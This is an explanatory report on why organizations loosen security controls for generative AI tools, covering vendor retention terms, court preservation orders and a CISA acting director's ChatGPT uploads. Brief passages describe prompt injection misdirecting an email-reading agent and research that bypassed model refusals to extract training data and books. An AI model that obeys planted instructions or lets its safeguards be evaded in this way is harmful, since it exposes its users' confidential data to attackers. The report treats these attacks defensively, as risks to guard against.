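# Why Organizations Relax Security Controls for Generative AI Tools, and the Leaks That Follow

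## What security controls are meant to do when staff use outside software

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images or computer code on request. The ones office workers encounter most often are chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, which answer typed requests using a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text. The prompt is everything a user sends to an assistant, including pasted text and uploaded files. It usually travels over the internet to the vendor, the company that operates the product, whose computers generate an answer and send it back.

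Employers have commonly kept payroll, e-mail and customer records with other companies for years, and their security teams have built up controls for sharing that data. A security control is any rule, contract term or piece of software that makes data less likely to reach the wrong person or limits the damage when it does. Many organizations apply these controls to their other suppliers but relax them for AI tools.

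Suppose a manufacturer's draft contract with a customer contains the customer's name, the prices, a discount that other customers do not get, and a disputed clause about who pays when deliveries are late. The contract would be useful to a competitor, and the manufacturer has very likely promised the customer to keep it confidential.

### The contract in a service the company has reviewed

Suppose the sales team wants to move its drafts into a new online service where several people can edit a contract together. Someone has to investigate the supplier before sales staff can upload their files. A draft guide from the US standards agency NIST (2024) called this research due diligence, placed it before any agreement, and treated it as the minimum for most suppliers, critical or not. The finished version, *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), lists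 five things to investigate: foreign ownership or control, where the product comes from, the supplier's resilience, its basic security practices, and the further suppliers it relies on. For the contract service, a reviewer would want to know which hosting company physically stores the drafts, whether the supplier has had a breach (unauthorized access by an attacker), and what it did afterwards.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of controls, makes this research part of a longer routine. The company lists the supplier in an inventory, names an employee as its contact, and classifies it, for example by how sensitive the data is. It then assesses the supplier, perhaps through a questionnaire or an outside auditor's report on the supplier's controls. Government departments in Britain follow much the same order. The UK government's *Securing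 SaaS tools for your organisation* (SaaS, or "software as a service", means programs that run on the supplier's machines) adds a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people whose personal details the service will hold. It also advises buyers to check, before choosing a tool, that they can get their data out again.

The next step is an agreement between the two companies. CIS suggests including terms on minimum security measures, encryption, notice of incidents and disposal of data. The manufacturer can then hold the supplier to reporting any break-in to the service and disposing of the drafts if the manufacturer stops using it.

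Once the service is running, employees reach it through single sign-on, logging in with their company identity instead of a separate password. The main benefit is that when somebody resigns, the IT department can end their access to every connected service by switching off one identity. The UK government's *Using cloud tools securely* (2019) advises civil servants to check with the IT team before opening an account, always register with a work email address, and hand over information before leaving.

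Inside the service, access to the draft should follow the principle of least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry defines this as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Two salespeople and a lawyer can open the contract, but warehouse staff can't. The UK government advises setting sharing to private by default, so that a careless click does not make the draft public. The service also logs who opened, changed or deleted the draft. If the customer's discount later turns up in a rival's sales pitch, investigators can start with that log.

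Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing text and files and warns about or blocks confidential material. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* page, such programs identify sensitive data by predefined rules and continuously monitor how people use, send and store it. These rules can easily recognize a file labeled "Confidential" or a column of payment card numbers, but they can miss a confidential paragraph about late deliveries because it looks like any other paragraph.

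The last step comes when the company stops using the service. CIS calls for closing accounts, ending the flow of data and securely disposing of any data the supplier still holds. The UK government also says that a supplier asked to delete data should confirm that it has done so.

Few companies do all of this for every supplier. CIS sorts its controls into three groups by how much an organization can manage. It expects the least equipped organizations to keep a supplier inventory and restrict access to data, but not to write security terms into contracts. It reserves supplier assessments, DLP, logs of access to sensitive data and secure decommissioning for the most demanding group. CIS also acknowledges that there is no universal standard for judging a supplier's security, so each customer uses its own checklist. A fair assessment of how a company controls an AI tool therefore compares it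 with what the company does for its other suppliers, which may be much less than the full sequence.

### The same contract in a personal chat assistant

A week later, one of the salespeople is stuck on the late-delivery clause. She opens a chat assistant in her browser, signs in with her personal email address, pastes in the whole draft and asks for friendlier wording. She gets a usable answer in seconds and copies it into the contract.

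Nobody at the manufacturer has reviewed the vendor for this purpose. The vendor may well be in the company's inventory already, because the engineering department bought accounts from it last year, but that review covered other accounts on other terms. The agreement that covers what the employee has just done is between her and the vendor, whose terms for individuals she accepted when she signed up. Those terms give the manufacturer no right to be told about an incident or to have the text deleted.

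Company sign-on doesn't apply either, because she used her own address. If she leaves for a competitor, the IT department will disable her company identity, but she will still have her assistant account, with the draft in its history.

Least privilege fails in a less obvious way. The permissions on the draft were correct, and she had a legitimate reason to read it. But an access list only controls who can open a file in the company's own systems, so it doesn't protect a copy that an authorized reader has pasted somewhere else.

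The logs are not much more useful. The contract service recorded that she opened the draft, which she does most days. Any record of the paste is with the vendor and in her private account. The manufacturer's network equipment may have logged a connection to the assistant's web address, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes text pasted into a browser as the kind of AI use that network controls could detect. Both apply only if her laptop was on the company network at the time.

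DLP is the only control in the sequence that can still work at this point, because it can run on the company's laptop or network without the vendor's cooperation. It works only if the company has bought it, it covers text typed into web pages, and one of its rules recognizes the contract. If she photographs the page with her own phone and uploads the picture, DLP has nothing to inspect.

End-of-contract deletion never happens because the manufacturer has no contract with the vendor. The salesperson can delete the conversation herself, but the manufacturer cannot require deletion, does not know there is anything to delete, and will not receive confirmation. How long the vendor then keeps a copy depends on its retention period, the time it stores prompts and answers before deleting them.

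NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* warns that an organization storing financial or personal information in an unapproved system could be breaching its duties even without an incident.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Researchers called workarounds like the salesperson's "shadow IT" long before chat assistants existed. Silic and Back's definition, quoted by Canale and Soulis, covers hardware, software and any other solutions that employees use within the organization "which have not received any formal IT department approval". The British government's National Cyber Security Centre instead defines it, in *Shadow IT* (2023), as the unknown assets that an organization uses for business purposes, including company data in a personal cloud account. The agency adds that malice is rarely the cause.

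The two definitions differ in a common situation. Suppose the sales manager knows that half the team uses private assistant accounts and says nothing. The practice is no longer unknown, at least to her, but nobody has approved it. For AI tools, the test of approval is more useful, because the same steps are still missing when a manager knows and stays silent. By that test, shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines it slightly more broadly, as use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight".

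Whether a company has approved a tool is separate from the type of account its staff use. A consumer account is free or personally paid and falls under the vendor's terms for individuals. An enterprise account rests on a contract between employer and vendor, with its own terms on data and controls for the employer's administrators. If a company allows staff to use an assistant's free version, that use is not shadow AI, but the company still has no contract, sign-on or logs. A marketing department can also buy enterprise accounts on its own budget without telling the IT department, in which case a contract exists but nobody has done the review. The UK government suggests paid versions of online tools for their security, management and auditing features, but those features help only where the organization administers the accounts, which it does not do when a salesperson pays for her own subscription.

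### Software that acts: AI agents and OAuth grants

So far the salesperson has chosen every word that left the company, but an AI agent may send out text she did not choose. An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out actions, such as reading files or running commands, with a user's permissions. Canale and Soulis distinguish agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. Agents differ because they run in a loop. The software turns the model's output into an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which produces content for people to use or act on, and agents, which plan and take actions without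 needing a person to step in.

Agents that work with online accounts often get access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application into a user's account on another service without learning the user's password. Say the salesperson tries an AI product that promises to sort her mail. Her company's mail provider shows her a window listing the access the product requests, perhaps to read all her messages and files, and she clicks "Allow". The mail provider then issues the product a token, a secret string that works like a key. With it, the product can read whatever she allowed, including documents that arrive next month, until the permission expires or somebody withdraws it.

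The draft contract can now leave the company without anyone pasting it. The access looks normal to the mail provider because an employee with a valid company identity approved it. Some companies let only an administrator approve such access, which gives them a natural point at which to review the supplier. In other companies, an employee can approve it with one click and no supplier review.

The six agencies consider least privilege critical for agents and illustrate why with a hypothetical case. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the day the agent starts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then do anything the agent can, including altering contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because each action ran under a trusted identity. An attacker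 may not need to take over a tool, because an agent that reads e-mail can also take instructions from it. A message with hidden commands may be enough to misdirect the agent, a technique known as prompt injection.

### The vendor, the public and the attacker

A leak occurs when confidential data reaches someone not cleared to have it. With AI tools, the recipient can be the vendor, the public or an attacker, and the consequences differ so much that the word "leak" means little unless the recipient is known.

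The vendor received the draft when the salesperson pressed Enter. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* (2026), Britain's NCSC has warned that a consumer service might store such information, retain it or use it to improve the product unless specific privacy controls are in place. The manufacturer has lost control of the document and may have broken its promise to the customer. This does not mean that anyone who could profit from the prices has seen them.

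Pasting the draft into the AI tool was a leak because the manufacturer had not cleared the AI vendor to hold it. The manufacturer had agreed that the contract-editing service could hold the same draft, for a known purpose and with a duty to dispose of it, but it had no such agreement with the AI vendor. If the salesperson had pasted the text into an enterprise account whose terms covered confidential documents, the same vendor would have received it and there would have been no leak. The draft may well have been no more likely to be stolen from the AI vendor than from the editing service, since a large vendor may guard its machines better than a small software firm does, and CIS notes that smaller suppliers are often the greater risk. But the manufacturer still had not agreed to let the AI vendor hold it.

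The draft becomes public if someone makes the conversation visible to strangers, for example by posting a share link where anyone can open it. In principle, it could also become public if the vendor trained a model on the text and the model later reproduced a passage for another user. Competitors can then see the customer's discount, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Supplier review would not have stopped someone from carelessly sharing the link, though making sharing private by default might have.

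An attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems, or logs in to the salesperson's account with a stolen password, gets whatever is stored there, whether one draft or two years of them. Agents can expose more than stored drafts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (2026) reports the British agency's warning that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent. Someone who steals the mail-sorting product's token doesn't need the salesperson's chat history, because they can read her mailbox directly, including every contract her colleagues have sent her.

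## What AI vendors keep and who may see it

The vendor now has the salesperson's draft contract, and what happens to it next depends mostly on the kind of account she used. Consumer and enterprise accounts provide a chat window, while a developer account provides an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send prompts to the model. Many products with AI features use a developer account behind the scenes, so an employee can send text through another company's account without knowing it.

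Vendors have separate rules for storing a prompt and for training on it, so a vendor can store a submitted contract for years without training on it. Storage puts a copy on the vendor's machines, where the vendor's staff, a court or an intruder might get access to it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, to better predict a large body of text.

### Default terms

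OpenAI may train its models on whatever users type or upload in ChatGPT's plans for individuals. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can opt out, but only for new conversations. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them, then schedules its own copies for deletion within 30 days.

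Anthropic, which makes Claude, may also take up to 30 days to erase deleted chats on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It trains on chats only if the user permits it, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says copies may then stay in its training systems for up to five years. Anthropic de-identifies those copies, which should remove the link to the account holder. The discount in the contract would probably remain, because it is not personal information.

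According to Google's *Gemini* page, Google automatically deletes consumer chats after 18 months by default, and users can shorten or lengthen that period. Google stated in March 2025 that it keeps chats read by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. Terms.Law, a website that publishes automated assessments of AI terms, found the same rule in June 2026. It also reported that Google trains on consumer chats by default, sends some of them to reviewers, and warns users not to enter confidential information. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops the training, though Google still stores each chat for 72 hours.

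In 2025, Microsoft's consumer Copilot worked much like ChatGPT. Microsoft kept conversations for 18 months by default and, in many countries, trained on them unless the user opted out.

With enterprise accounts, the default switches to not training on customer data. OpenAI promises not to train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless the customer opts in. Microsoft makes a similar promise in *Privacy and protections* for prompts sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Google said in April 2025 that it did not train on chats in the Gemini app for Workspace, its office suite, or have people review them.

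Even on its Business and Enterprise plans, OpenAI saves chats indefinitely unless somebody deletes them. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can have chats deleted automatically, but only after 90 days or more. On the Business plan, each user decides how long to keep their chats. A company that leaves the Enterprise settings alone may therefore build up years of pasted contracts, and anyone who gets into the right account could read them all.

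Vendors store data from developer accounts mainly for abuse monitoring, which means looking for people who use their models to do harm. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic also deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* In 2025, Google could use prompts from its API's free tier to improve its products and let people read them, but it did not train on prompts from paying customers. A developer who tests an internal tool on the free tier would easily miss this difference.

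| Account | Training by default | Normal storage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business | No | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | Until deletion or the employer's limit (90 days or more), then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; longer for some features |
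| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training systems if the user allows training |
| Claude for Work and Claude Enterprise | No | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | No | Up to 30 days; longer for some features |
| Gemini, personal account | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people reviewed |
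| Gemini app in Workspace (2025 terms) | No | Up to 18 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | No | Under the employer's Microsoft 365 controls |

### What keeps data longer

The retention periods in the table apply when nothing unusual happens. Safety flags are the exception users can least predict, because software raises them. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, for both commercial and consumer accounts. OpenAI sets no maximum and may keep API logs beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. A security analyst who asks an assistant to explain a piece of malware seems more likely to be flagged than a salesperson who asks about a late-delivery clause.

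People may also read flagged conversations. Anthropic requires 30-day logs with its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read these conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as a safety flag. The company records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Users who have opted out of training can unknowingly allow it by clicking a feedback button. If the salesperson has turned off training in ChatGPT and then clicks thumbs-up because she likes the friendlier clause, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the contract. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates it, and keeps it for five years on both consumer and commercial accounts.

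ChatGPT can save an uploaded document to an area called Library or Space, where it remains even if the user deletes the chat. A file added to a custom GPT (a version of the assistant that a user has set up for one task) stays until somebody deletes the GPT. If ChatGPT reads a message from the user's mailbox during a chat, OpenAI keeps that data with the conversation even after the user disconnects the mailbox. Anthropic leaves raw content from connected services such as Google Drive out of its training data, unless the user copies it into the chat. ChatGPT can also save notes from earlier chats, called memories, to use in later ones, and a memory may remain after the user deletes the original chat.

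ChatGPT users can open a temporary chat, which does not appear in their history or create memories. OpenAI does not train on these chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to its page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Claude's incognito chats are similar, and Anthropic does not train on them even when the user has allowed training on their other chats.

### Zero data retention

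Under zero data retention, the vendor does not store prompts and answers after responding, with stated exceptions. Consumer accounts have no setting for it. OpenAI offers it to API customers, who must get prior approval and accept extra requirements, including responsibility for their users' conduct. A second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer use features that store data.

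Even an approved customer has to watch which features its software uses, because OpenAI's list of API functions marks many as ineligible, including stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and hosted agents. An engineer who uploads the contract through the file-storage function leaves a copy on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes it, regardless of the agreement. Text that the model passes to an outside tool falls under that tool's retention rules. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

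On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for two of the most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention for its other models. Its reason was that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and a vendor that deletes each request immediately can't see the pattern. Consumer users saw no change because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

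In August, OpenAI took the opposite position, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep the option for its newest models. It also described a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks would look across related requests while the content stayed in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI would receive only the type of risk found. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies. However, OpenAI's API terms allow it to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers on written notice.

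Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position within weeks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. Anthropic's new scheme lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and review any flags themselves. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default minimum retention for the Fable and Mythos models was still 30 days, but eligible customers could temporarily use Fable with zero data retention in their own internal applications. A company that signed a zero-retention agreement in 2025 therefore can't assume the agreement covers the model its staff use now.

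### When terms change after the data has gone

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user sent feedback or opted in. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* reflects those earlier rules, under which the company also kept feedback data for ten years. In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max that required users to decide whether to allow training. The news article *Anthropic Privacy Update* gave the deadline as September 28, 2025, but Anthropic later moved it to October 8. The new terms did not apply to commercial accounts.

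The five-year period applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after switching the training setting on. Suppose the salesperson pasted her contract in July 2025, under the old rules, allowed training in October, and returned to the same chat in November to ask for a shorter version. Anthropic may use the entire conversation, so the contract she pasted in July would be eligible for training too. If she later turns the setting off, Anthropic will stop using her chats for future training, but it does not remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models.

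A court can also override a vendor's terms. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of copying, and they objected that OpenAI was deleting some of them. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

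The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, and API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI did not have, as exempt. Team, since renamed Business, was a paid plan for businesses, so the order covered some employers that had a contract with OpenAI.

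On June 26, 2025, District Judge Sidney Stein denied OpenAI's request to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. The two sides later agreed to the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, which ended the general duty to preserve data as of September 26 but required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer had to keep data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but that certain agreed accounts remained under preservation. OpenAI said later in October that it would keep the remaining data,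 from April to September 2025, in a locked store open only to a small legal and security team.

The publishers also won access to chats that users had never deleted. In November 2025 OpenAI was resisting a demand for a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Stein upheld the demand in January 2026, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The National Law Review described three safeguards that Wang had relied on: reducing the sample from tens of billions of logs, removing identifying details, and an order restricting what the parties may do with the material. The chance that any single log was included was at most about one in 500,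 but a contract pasted into a personal account in 2023 could still have ended up with a newspaper's lawyers.

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million output logs in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused the company of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million de-identified conversations before the Times sued, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. No court has ruled on that claim, but OpenAI's help page exempts already de-identified chats from its 30-day deletion. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting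 for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a full trial), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### One file in four accounts

Suppose the salesperson's contract goes to OpenAI on December 1, 2026 through each of four kinds of account. Nobody deletes anything, no safety system flags the file, and the terms don't change. In the two API cases, the company's software sends the file in a single request.

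| Account | After 1 day | After 31 days | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, default settings | In the chat, perhaps also in Library; open to use in training | The same | The same, perhaps with a copy in training data |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, 90-day limit | In the chat, perhaps also in Library | The same | Gone |
| API, standard terms | In abuse logs and in a stored response | Gone from the logs; stored response due for deletion | Gone |
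| API, zero data retention | Nothing, once a temporary cache expires after at most 24 hours | Nothing | Nothing |

The Enterprise copy is deleted only because the employer set a retention limit. Without one, the Enterprise row would match the Plus row except for training. The two API rows depend on how the engineer wrote the software. If it had used the file-storage function, a copy would remain after two years in both cases.

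If the Plus user deletes the chat on the first evening, it should be gone from OpenAI's systems by day 31, but a copy in Library stays until she deletes that too. The two-year column also differs by vendor. A personal Gemini account on default settings would have deleted the chat after 18 months, unless a reviewer had read it. A Claude Pro account with training allowed could still have the chat in both its history and the training systems, and the training copy could last three more years.

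If the user had instead uploaded the file on June 1, 2025, and deleted the chat the next day, the Plus conversation would be in the April to September 2025 store, and OpenAI may still hold it eighteen months later unless it came from Europe. The court order also covered the standard API request. It exempted Enterprise and zero-retention customers, but no one choosing between the accounts that morning would have had reason to consider that.

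### Does a pasted document train the model?

By default, AI vendors do not train models on text from enterprise accounts or paid API use, though many employees believe that anything they type trains the model and may appear in a stranger's chat. Vendors may train on text from consumer accounts, but they do so separately from the chat, using collected data, and the result is a new version of the model. The model's parameters do not change while it answers. When a user pastes in a contract, the assistant's software sends the text to the model again with every turn of that conversation. If the assistant refers to the contract a week later, the software has looked up a saved chat or memory belonging to the same user.

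The second half of the belief depends on memorization, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of passages from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. Larger models did so more often. Passages were also easier to recover when they occurred many times in the data or when the models were given a longer beginning.

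Chat products do not reliably prevent models from revealing their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and printed other text, some of it copied from its training data, including personal contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200.

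Research since 2025 has tested much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that even large models had not memorized most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial products in *Extracting books from production language models*. They got past the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered whole books nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about three quarters of the Harry Potter novel without their bypassing any refusals, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent.

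These are famous books whose text probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, unlike a contract that one person pasted once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied an easier attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, in which the attacker already has a document and only wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Even with many comparison models, the attack scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

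That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that a rival could pull the salesperson's contract out of a model. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted some strings that appeared in only one training document, though sometimes many times within it. None of these studies tested consumer chats that a vendor had trained on, and outsiders don't know which chats those are. The studies also used models that are older and probably smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and memorization increases with model size. OpenAI has a filter that blocks the regurgitation of protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's report on the 88 million logs, but a filter built for published works presumably wouldn't recognize a private contract.

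To extract the discount, a rival would also have to prompt the model with something close to the surrounding text. Even then, they couldn't tell the real figure from a guess, because a model that had never seen the contract would also give a plausible number. Repetition would make extraction more likely, so a password or standard clause that hundreds of employees paste in identical form is riskier to put into training data than a price that occurs in one draft. Strangers have read other people's chats, but the well-documented cases resulted from share links and software faults, which don't depend on training.

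## How organizations loosen their rules for AI tools

Employers decide which AI tools their staff may use and how hard to work at keeping them off the others, though they cannot change a vendor's terms for consumer accounts. Many begin with a strict rule and then loosen it. Some ban AI tools outright and later narrow or drop the ban. Sometimes an employer exempts one person, or publishes a rule but installs nothing to enforce it. Sometimes a manager knows that staff use an unapproved assistant and lets them continue. An AI feature can also come into use under the approval already given to an older product.

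### An exception for the head of a cyber defense agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. DHS had already changed its position on chat assistants once by the time CISA's acting director asked to use one.

DHS began letting employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude in 2023, but only with public information, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). In December 2024 it launched its own assistant, DHSChat, for about 19,000 headquarters staff and some pilot users elsewhere. In May 2025 it abruptly cut off all commercial AI tools after it suspected staff of misusing them with sensitive data, according to a Reuters report summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Coast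 Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members in June to stop using such tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) directed them instead to DHSChat, which could take material marked "for official use only", a label for unclassified documents that the public should not see.

Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director that May. Shortly afterwards he personally asked for permission to use ChatGPT, three DHS officials told Politico, whose story TechRepublic retells in *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). He got it, though DHS still blocked the site for most employees. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. None were classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and DHS already had an approved tool for documents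 with that marking.

CISA's security sensors detected the uploads and issued a series of automated warnings. One official said several came in the first week of August. The exception had apparently removed the block on the website but left the monitoring in place, so the agency learned of the uploads but did not keep the documents from reaching OpenAI.

OpenAI is the only reported outside recipient. Judging by studies of extraction from language models, a document that one person uploaded once is unlikely to surface in other users' answers, a concern TechRepublic raised. Getting the files back was probably the harder problem. If Gottumukkala had an ordinary consumer account, the preservation order in the New York Times case covered his chats even if he deleted them.

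CISA confirmed the exception and disputed the rest. Its director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, told reporters that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, pointed out that this date does not fit with warnings in August. The sensors may have flagged older uploads late, or he may have kept using ChatGPT after the exception ran out. Only the upload records could show which.

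After the warnings, Gottumukkala reviewed his uploads with senior DHS officials, according to two of Politico's sources. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess the harm. He also met CISA's own chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle "for official use only" documents. In such cases, DHS policy calls for an investigation and a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. DHS has not published its review's conclusions.

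Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on February 5, nine days after Politico's story, and asked for answers by February 19 (Grassley, 2026). He wanted to know why Gottumukkala had needed the public version of ChatGPT, what limits came with the permission, and whether anyone had given him guidance on them. He also requested a copy of every uploaded document and the unredacted review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

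No answer appears to be public. Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again on June 11 about a different leak and referred to his February letter, but did not mention a reply.

Judging the exception depends mostly on whether it limited the data Gottumukkala could upload. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said he had authority to upload the contracting documents. Its *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* blamed procurement and governance failures as well as his own judgment, though it also called the episode a firing offense. But CISA has confirmed only that he could use ChatGPT. Until May 2025, every DHS employee with access could enter only public information. An exception on the same terms would have let him use ChatGPT but not upload these documents, so he would have broken its terms. If the exception set no limit on data, whoever granted it gave the head of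 the agency more freedom than ordinary staff had under the old, looser policy.

Gottumukkala left CISA on February 26, 2026, when DHS moved him to its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) confirmed the move with a senior official. The move seems unlikely to have been a penalty for the uploads. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, he had by then also failed a polygraph test and reassigned staff who had helped administer it, and the official who confirmed the move praised his "remarkable job". A few hours before his removal, he had succeeded in pushing out CISA's chief information officer, with whom he had clashed.

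### Written rules without enforcement

Exceptions require someone's approval, but an employer can also loosen its rules without deciding to, by telling staff what not to enter into an AI assistant and installing nothing to detect violations. In November 2026, the security company BlackFog published results on this from a survey it had commissioned of 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. The figures below come from Mitchell (2026), *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*.

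| What respondents reported about their organization | Share |
|---|---|
| It has an AI usage policy | 98% |
| It backs its wider AI policy with comprehensive technical controls | 56% |
| It has a written rule on what staff must not enter in prompts, with no technical enforcement | 35% |
| It can block or restrict unapproved AI tools | 54% |
| It can detect unapproved AI use but not consistently stop it | 32% |
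| It can identify the users or departments sending data to AI tools | 62% |
| It has some record of the types of data that left through AI tools | 48% |
| AI agents acting for employees fall outside its existing controls | 56% |
| It has had sensitive data exposed through an AI tool | 47% |

BlackFog sells the kind of control that many of these companies lack. McCague (2026) announced the results in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*, on a BlackFog website that also advertises "an independent control layer for AI". BlackFog chose the questions, and a finding that written policies are not enough helps it sell software, though that is no reason to think the numbers are false.

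The answers also have weaknesses unrelated to who paid for them. Respondents judged for themselves whether their controls were "comprehensive", and people who run a company's security have some reason to be generous, so 56% may be too high. The 47% could easily be too low, because about half of the organizations have no record of what kinds of data went out and would learn of an exposure only if something else revealed it.

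Microsoft, another security vendor, got a broadly similar result in its 2026 Data Security Index, in which 47% of more than 1,700 security leaders said they were implementing controls aimed at generative AI. The surveys are worded differently, and a company can be implementing a control that doesn't work yet, but both suggest that around half of large organizations have gone beyond a written policy.

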